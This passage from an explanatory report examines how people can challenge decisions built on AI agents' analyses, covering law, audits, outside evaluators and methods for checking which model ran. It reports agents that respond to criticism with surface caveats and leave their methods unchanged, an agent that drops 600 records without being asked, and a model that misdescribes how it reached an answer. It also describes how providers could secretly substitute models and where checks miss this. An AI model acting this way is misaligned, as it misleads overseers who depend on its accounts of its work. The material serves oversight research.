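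The European Commission has proposed to relax Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the change would abandon a general ban on solely automated decisions. National governments seem less keen than the Commission. An early draft from the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and the list of GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't include Article 22. The existing article still applies, because negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to the law firm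 Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, even if a human took part. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Hirsbrunner and colleagues treat this right to an explanation as an extension of the right to contest. The explanation can supply grounds for a challenge, but Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

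It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same list, so a deployer could argue that the right is postponed too.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. Since its main data-protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations have had much more freedom to make significant decisions solely by automated means. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules should still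 apply when a manager approves every output without reading it.

None of these laws would help the training provider much. It is a company, the 0.4 describes thousands of people rather than any one person, and an official decided to end the funding. The SCHUFA ruling might overcome the last obstacle but not the first two. Many analyses, including policy evaluations, market forecasts and safety studies, are in the same position because they inform decisions without making one about a named person. One of the 600 could use the GDPR's separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but correcting an address would not change the estimate.

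The provider would do better under ordinary administrative law, where a court can ask whether the city ignored relevant information. A clause in the provider's funding agreement would be better still if it gave the provider the right to see the analysis and set a deadline for an answer.

### Effective challenge in banks

Since 2011, American bank regulators have expected banks to challenge their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the original advice on 17 April 2026. It retains the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who have the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get it changed. These requirements are close to the incentives, competence and influence that the 2011 version asked for.

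This is close to what the city needs in a reviewer. The emphasis on influence is especially useful, because a reviewer can't get mistakes corrected if everyone can ignore them. Bank staff are also supposed to challenge a model throughout its life, so they may catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. But the process is internal, so a customer who loses a loan gets no notice, access or answer from it.

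The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A regression that an agent wrote may still count as an ordinary statistical model, so a bank could sensibly apply the principles to the agent's output even though the guidance doesn't cover the agent. The OCC (2026) announced that it and the other regulators involved planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

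### Experts who rejected two agents' papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when experts examine an agent's work closely. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

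The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mostly to method and scope. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the results came from choices the agent had made after seeing the data. Viet Nguyen objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal inside the model would work, which he called "a huge leap".

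The agents did well on much of what this report has covered. They completed all the engineering without help and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The papers failed because the evidence didn't support the conclusions, and it took someone who knew the subject to establish that.

The agents also handled criticism badly. During the runs they received many rounds of negative AI reviews, and they usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats without rethinking the data or the method. If a city passed the provider's objection back to its agent, the agent might likewise add a sentence about people without an address and leave the 0.4 unchanged. The reviewer should therefore specify what the agent has to redo and check that it did so.

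Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewers also often disagree, and two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different verdicts on about a quarter of them. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the verdicts are better evidence of what an expert challenge can find than of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

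### An outside reader and a government report

A challenge can also succeed without a procedure. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte reviewed a system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited a nonexistent book under a colleague's name. He found other such references, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

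In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but didn't say that AI had caused the errors. The tools may not have counted as an agent.

Rudge had not been told that AI was involved, and he had no formal standing. He succeeded because anyone can look up a reference, he knew the field, and the press took an interest. If the fault had been a filter in a script on the department's server, he would have had nothing to look up.

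The correction was also narrower than it appears. The department said that the substance and recommendations were unchanged. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular source. Citing a real source answers the objection that the reference was invented, but someone still has to check whether the source supports the claim.

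### Asking the agent for its reasons

If the provider's director asked the agent why it dropped the 600 people, to resolve the dispute, the agent would generate a new explanation rather than recall its reasons. An agent in a new session has no memory of the run. If someone gives it the log, it can only work from what it reads there, as anyone else would.

A model can be wrong even about how it did a task it has just finished. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. The researchers found that it had instead used one pathway to estimate the approximate total and another to work out the last digit.

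The agent's answer can still be a useful lead. The reviewer can ask which line of code removed the 600 people, or which other regressions kept them, and check the reply against the files. If she can't check a reason, she shouldn't accept it as an answer to the provider's challenge.

### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

An AI reviewer could examine the provider's objection in minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of many language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's might be, even if the model comes from another company.

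AI review can be useful despite shared blind spots. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could send its paper to a subagent that saw only the finished text and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts' reviews, including the hand-picked examples and the sweeping conclusion. It was much worse at prioritizing problems. It listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

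Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. A city under pressure could make the same mistake if it were able to choose among several AI reviewers after seeing their verdicts.

The city should therefore choose the AI reviewer in advance and test it on both sound analyses and ones with planted errors. It can use the reviewer to find possible faults, but a person should decide whether to reject a challenge.

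### Whether a human reviewer will disagree with the machine

People often defer to a computer's answer, which is a serious problem for any right to human review. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 per cent and about 45 per cent. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than teams without AI, and they may have had a similar problem.

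Expertise therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. The experts who rejected the two agents' papers didn't defer, but they had spent months on the same questions, and few of a city's reviewers will have done that.

It could also help to give the reviewer the question and a description of the records before she sees the 0.4, and have her write down whom she would include. If she would have kept people without an address, she will notice the filter that removes them when she reads the code. The city can also plant known errors in some of the analyses she reviews and count how many she finds. If she misses most of them, her approval of the other analyses is weak evidence that they are correct.

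### Too many challenges

Agents make objections as easy to produce as analyses. A provider could have an agent write 500 objections overnight, and a city with two statisticians could not answer them all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a similar backlog in science. The two researchers gave groups of coding agents a topic or a field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimated would take them months to review in full.

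They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. This makes the problem harder, because a spam filter that could remove 500 bad objections would not help with 500 reasonable ones.

The city can ask that each objection identify a claim in the report, give evidence and explain how the result or the decision would change. Scripts can check factual points, such as a wrong total, and software can group objections that concern the same choice, so that all the objections about missing addresses need only one rerun. The reviewer can start with the objections that could move the estimate across the 0.8-point threshold for funding.

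A fee or a cap on the number of objections would be simpler, but it would mostly deter people with little money or a complicated case. EU governments have proposed a better test for requests to see personal data. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat requests as excessive if it can show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Under a similar rule, the city could refuse one objection reworded 500 times, but it would have to answer forty different objections from a provider that wants its funding back.

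The city also controls how much there is to challenge. If it uses agents to produce fifty evaluations a year, it should budget for answering objections to all fifty. If it can't afford that, it should publish fewer evaluations or stop basing funding decisions on them.

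## Trade secrets and closed models

When the training provider asks for the script that dropped the 600 people, the city may reply that the script is its supplier's trade secret. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is commercially valuable because few people know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some of what went into the 0.4 clearly fits that description, but a line of code that removes people with no current address fits it much less well.

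### What companies withhold

The model provider, the vendor that built the agent and the city can each withhold something. The table shows how much damage this does when saved code produces the final number, as in the city's analysis.

| Withheld item | Usual holder | Reproducibility | Traceability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Serious once the provider retires the model | Slight | Slight |
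| Training data | Model provider | Slight for a rerun, but nobody can rebuild the model | Moderate, because the model may have seen a published answer | Slight |
| System prompt | Vendor or model provider | Serious for an outsider's fresh run | Serious, because an instruction may explain a choice | Moderate |
| Raw reasoning text | Model provider | None for saved code or a replay | Moderate | Slight |
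| Vendor's tools | Vendor | Severe if a tool changes the data or computes the result | Severe | Severe |
| Clients' data | City | Severe for outsiders | Severe for outsiders | Severe unless the city arranges safe access |

A closed tool can do the most harm. Suppose the agent sends the 8,000 records to a tool on the vendor's server, which returns 7,400. If the city logs both files, the auditor can compare them, find that everyone missing lacks a current address, and so work out the tool's rule for dropping records without seeing the vendor's code. But if the tool also ran the regression and returned only "0.4", she would have no filtered file to compare with the original.

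A hidden system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's question) can be almost as damaging. If the vendor's prompt restricts the agent to complete records, the city might blame the model for a choice the vendor made. The city could then switch to another model and still get the same filter.

Secret weights hinder an auditor less than one might expect, because she couldn't read the reason for an exclusion in billions of numbers anyway. She needs someone to run the model for her. Secret training data mainly affects how far she can trust agreement between runs. If the training data included a published evaluation of the same programme, the model might repeat that evaluation's answer every time.

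### What the city can disclose by itself

The city can show the training provider most of what happened in the run without revealing anything about the model's weights or how it was trained. It can hand over the question, the scripts, the output of every regression, the name of the model snapshot and the record of approvals. In the dispute about the 600 people, the script and its input and output files are enough to show what the filter did.

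How much of the record the city holds depends on how it bought the agent. If the city runs the agent's software on its own machines and calls a hosted model, every prompt and response passes through those machines, and the city can save them all. If it uploads its records to a vendor's website and downloads a finished report, the vendor holds the record of the work. The contract should therefore require the vendor to export the scripts, the discarded results, and the inputs and outputs of each tool. It should also let the city show them to anyone who challenges the result, because the training provider can't use a file that the city may read but not share.

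The records of 8,000 people belong to the city, which has good reason to keep them secret. It can still let the training provider's statistician work with coded records in a secure room, or run her analysis script itself and return only the totals. Neither arrangement involves the model provider.

### Hidden reasoning text

Providers of the leading closed models generally don't give customers the original text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI started this practice in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It said that it wanted to protect its competitive advantage and to monitor the model through its unpolished reasoning, which meant it couldn't train that text to suit users.

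By 2025, companies commonly compromised by providing a summary of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models, a different model wrote the summary. Google's programming interface also returned summaries. The details vary between models and contracts, but companies have continued to keep the full reasoning secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts the company data it handles into four levels of sensitivity. In August 2026, it placed hidden reasoning in the second-highest level, along with outputs from private models (METR, 2026).

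The providers do share the original text with some outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The city's auditor would need a similar agreement and would have to ask quickly, because providers keep their logs for a limited time.

Without the raw text, the auditor can still replay the run, because the agent's software worked without that text the first time. But she loses leads. If the raw text contained "the instructions say complete records, so I will drop these" and the summary recorded only that the agent cleaned the data, she would have no reason to look at the instructions. The loss is limited, since even the full text wouldn't prove why the model dropped anyone. The city can make up for part of the loss by telling the agent to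 write a reason for each exclusion into a file before it runs the script, so that she has something to test.

### The companies' case for secrecy

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that outside evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

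Secrecy can also stop people from gaming a system. If the city announced that it would judge every course by employment after six months, providers could look for jobs that last exactly that long. This is a good reason to keep some criteria confidential before an evaluation, but a poor one to hide them afterwards, when providers can no longer change what happened to their graduates.

Evaluators also have secrets, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could tune its model to them. The position paper therefore argues that external evaluation must protect both sides, and finds that existing methods protect evaluators least. The city's auditor has the same problem if she plants errors in the data to test whether the vendor's agent finds them, because the vendor will see every record she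 sends.

Companies owe confidentiality to their clients. Anthropic does not give even its most trusted evaluators access to customer data. A vendor that works for several cities would also be right to refuse to show one city another city's records.

These arguments are strong for weights, training methods and other people's data. They are harder to judge for a vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model, because its prompts and data-cleaning rules may be all that distinguishes it from competitors but are also what a reviewer most needs to see. Large laboratories face the same conflict. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that important intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

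### Secret scores in court

Courts have dealt with secret algorithms several times, though the best-known cases concern scoring programs with fixed formulas.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a report rating the defendant, Eric Loomis, a high risk. The rating came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer kept the weighting of its factors secret. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't check the calculation's accuracy. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including one about the secrecy, and ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

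Being able to check the inputs protects people less when an agent does the work, because an agent decides during the run which inputs to use, whereas COMPAS applied the same formula to everyone. Each of the 600 people could confirm that the city's record about them was correct without ever learning that the agent had left it out. *Loomis* also leaves open whether a court would accept a secret analysis as the main basis for a decision, since the score in that case was only one consideration.

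In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of software from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district used the scores in decisions about dismissal, but SAS kept its calculations secret from both the teachers and the district. A federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were right. He rejected their other claims and didn't order SAS to disclose its code. In his view, when a public body relies on a secret algorithm that can't be checked, the proper remedy is to stop the policy and keep the trade secret protected.

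That remedy would suit the city's case, because a court could set aside the funding decision without deciding what the vendor must reveal. But the Houston dispute settled before the judge made a final ruling on how much access would have been enough. The training provider would also have to show that it had a legally protected interest in the funding, as a teacher can have in a job. An agreement that the city may end at any time might not create such an interest.

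In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a conflict between explaining an automated decision and protecting a trade secret. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that the City Council of Vienna then had to enforce the Austrian court's decision, and the question of what the company had to disclose went to the Court of Justice.

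CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give them to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

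The words "actually applied" could be demanding for an organisation that uses an agent, because a general account of how the agent usually cleans data wouldn't describe what it did in one run. The organisation would need the trace. Nondeterminism also complicates the suggestion about different data. If the agent rejects a customer but accepts her when someone raises her income by €200, the change might be due to the income or to chance. The organisation would have to run both versions several times to tell which.

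The ruling doesn't settle how much detail about an agent would be enough, or what happens when a model provider withholds facts from the company that has to explain the decision. It is also based on a person's right to information about her own data, so the training provider couldn't use the ruling to challenge the 0.4.

### Inspection by a bound outsider

The Court of Justice's solution lets someone see the secret without making it public. The city could similarly have an independent statistician sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the vendor's tool and report whether it removed the 600 people. The training provider would then get an answer but not the evidence, so it matters a lot who chooses the statistician and what she may publish.

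In 2026, the large AI companies negotiated over how much control they would have over what outside evaluators publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. Two unnamed people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

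METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

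Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public. METR is at the third level, which adds employee-like access.

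thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

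These evaluators study whether models are dangerous, not whether a customer's analysis is right, and a team of six couldn't review every city's regressions. The city could still usefully base its contract on their terms. Under them, the vendor could ask the statistician to leave out its code, but couldn't veto her finding that the tool dropped 600 people. She could also say what the vendor had refused to show her and how much that weakened her conclusion. METR's report on the four developers similarly states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

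The inspection should also test a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. If the city's vendor claims that its tool "removes only duplicate records", the statistician could refute that by finding one person who appears once in the input and not at all in the output.

Outside inspection creates some risk of leaks. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) describes the protections it uses, such as hardware-based logins, preapproved devices, and controls that let researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to see. A statistician who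 works alone probably can't match these protections, so inspecting the tool on the vendor's premises may be safer.

Independence is harder to ensure, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The city can avoid this by having the training provider and the vendor agree on the statistician, or by asking a court or professional body to appoint her.

### Keeping a retired model in escrow

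In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it only under agreed conditions. A model provider could deposit the weights of each retired snapshot with a trusted institution, which would run them for an auditor without letting the auditor copy them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired weights, but it holds them itself and doesn't promise to run them to help resolve disputes.

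Escrow would let the city's auditor run the task again after the model was no longer available on the market. The deposit would have to include the serving software, the settings and any hidden instructions, and the institution would need suitable hardware. Otherwise she might get a different answer and be unable to tell whether the model or the setup had caused it. Even with a perfect deposit, she would learn only what the model tends to do with this task, not what happened in the original run.

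The cost is easiest to justify for models used in decisions that people can challenge for years, such as those in court cases or medicine. For one city's evaluation, running the model twenty times while it is available and keeping the results would be far cheaper.

### Proving which model ran

A trace can contain the model's name, but the provider supplies that name, and it may not reveal a fault in how the provider ran the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such faults. When Moonshot AI evaluated companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, some vendors' tool calls were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. In the other, a bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the system from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If a city's agent used the model during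 those weeks, its trace would have contained the correct name even though the model wasn't working properly.

Hardware attestation can provide better evidence than the model's name if the protected processor signs a checksum of the model's weights as well as of the program. If the provider has published the checksum for that snapshot, the city can confirm that those weights ran without seeing them. The city still has to trust the processor's manufacturer. The signature also covers only what ran on that processor, so it doesn't rule out that a closed tool on another server dropped the 600 people.

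Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. They let someone prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider would first publish a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then prove that the answer came from those weights.

These proofs are still far too slow for an agent. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites the zkLLM system, which needs 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another with a 13-billion-parameter model. *TOPLOC* estimates that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check. Karvonen and colleagues instead describe the two stages as making the commitment and producing the proof. Both accounts multiply the times by 2,000, which may be too pessimistic if one proof can cover many tokens. But even a single proof takes more than 13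 minutes, and an agent may make hundreds of model calls.

Statistical checks take much less computation. A checker reruns the model and tests whether any differences from the original output are small enough to come from rounding. The table shows what two projects report.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the method detected in tests |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | Every change of model, prompt or numerical precision tested, with no false alarms |
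| Token-DiFR | The random seed | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A short fingerprint of the model's internal state | 4-bit weights with 2 tokens |

"4-bit weights" means the provider stores each number in the model with 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse, so a provider has a motive to do it without disclosing it.

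TOPLOC uses the activations in the model's last layer. After every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into a short code. The checker feeds the finished text through the model and compares her values with the provider's. In the format most providers use, she rejects the output if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much. A run of 100,000 tokens would need about 0.8 megabytes of codes.

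The checker can work faster than the provider because she processes all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Karvonen and colleagues say this often handles three to five times as many tokens per second, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) gives a speedup of "up to 100×" for TOPLOC. The INTELLECT-2 project used TOPLOC to check work done by untrusted computers. It could audit a random sample of that work and penalise cheating, which gave the computers' owners a reason to be honest even when nobody was checking.

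Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for every model, miss minor changes such as reduced precision, although Ong and colleagues report perfect detection of precision changes. They could both be right if they tested different changes. A more basic gap is that TOPLOC shows that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, feed it through the correct model, save the resulting codes and pass the check.

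Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking the random draw. Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If ℓᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* the temperature and *g*ᵢ the noise produced by the seed, the total is

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

A checker with the same seed gets the same noise. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, "drop" has a score of 2 and noise of 0.3, while "keep" has a score of 1 and noise of 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so an honest provider should return "drop". If it returns "keep", the checker records a difference of 0.2. Rounding can cause occasional tiny differences, but not frequent large ones, so the checker averages the differences over many tokens.

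Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. Honest providers and checkers agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Detection of 4-bit weights scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers set the test to raise false alarms for at most 1 per cent of honest batches, so a city that checked 100 honest batches should expect no more than about one false alarm.

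Subtler changes take more tokens to detect. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory usually took between 1,000 and 5,000. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest providers used different kinds of GPU, but it could when the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's.

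If the provider won't share the seed, the checker can measure how likely each token was under the correct model. This can take five to ten times as much text as checking with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks right.

TOPLOC and both versions of DiFR require the checker to have the model's weights and the complete text it processed, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. The city therefore can't use them to check closed models such as GPT or Claude. An escrow institution or a bound auditor inside the provider could run the check and publish the result without revealing the model. A pass would rule out the secret substitution of another model, but the correct model may still have dropped the 600 people, even if it ran perfectly.

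### Open weights as an alternative

A city that downloads a model avoids many of these problems. It can keep its own copy, choose deterministic software, read the raw reasoning, record every instruction and give an auditor a copy of everything. If it rents the model from a hosting company instead, it can use Token-DiFR for spot checks, because anyone can obtain the weights for comparison. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with queries at temperature zero, which need no shared seed.

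But open weights don't show where the model came from. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what else shapes a trained model, including the training code, data, settings, random numbers drawn during training, software and hardware. Someone with only the weights can't rebuild the model, or even confirm that the published training procedure produced it. The city's auditor couldn't rule out that the model had learned from an earlier evaluation of the same programme.

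Definitions of "open" differ on how much of this a developer must publish. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data itself, which developers often can't legally redistribute. The top level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw data, along with logs and intermediate versions of the model. Hatta points out that even with all of this, someone who repeated the training might not get identical weights.

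The city needs to rerun the model much more than it needs to rebuild it, and the weights are enough to rerun it. A more practical concern is that the most capable models are usually closed. To measure how much capability it would lose by choosing an open model, the city can run an open and a closed model on old evaluations whose errors it already knows. If the open model finds the missing-address problem as often as the closed one, the closed model's higher score on a general benchmark is a poor reason to accept its secrecy.

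The choice between an open and a closed model also depends on what the model does in the analysis. When it only writes the code for a regression, the city can use a closed model, save the code and let anyone with access to the data rerun it. When the model reads 8,000 sets of case notes and decides why each person left the programme, its judgements become part of the data. The auditor can check a sample by hand, but she needs the model to repeat them all under the same conditions, so open weights are much more valuable in this case.
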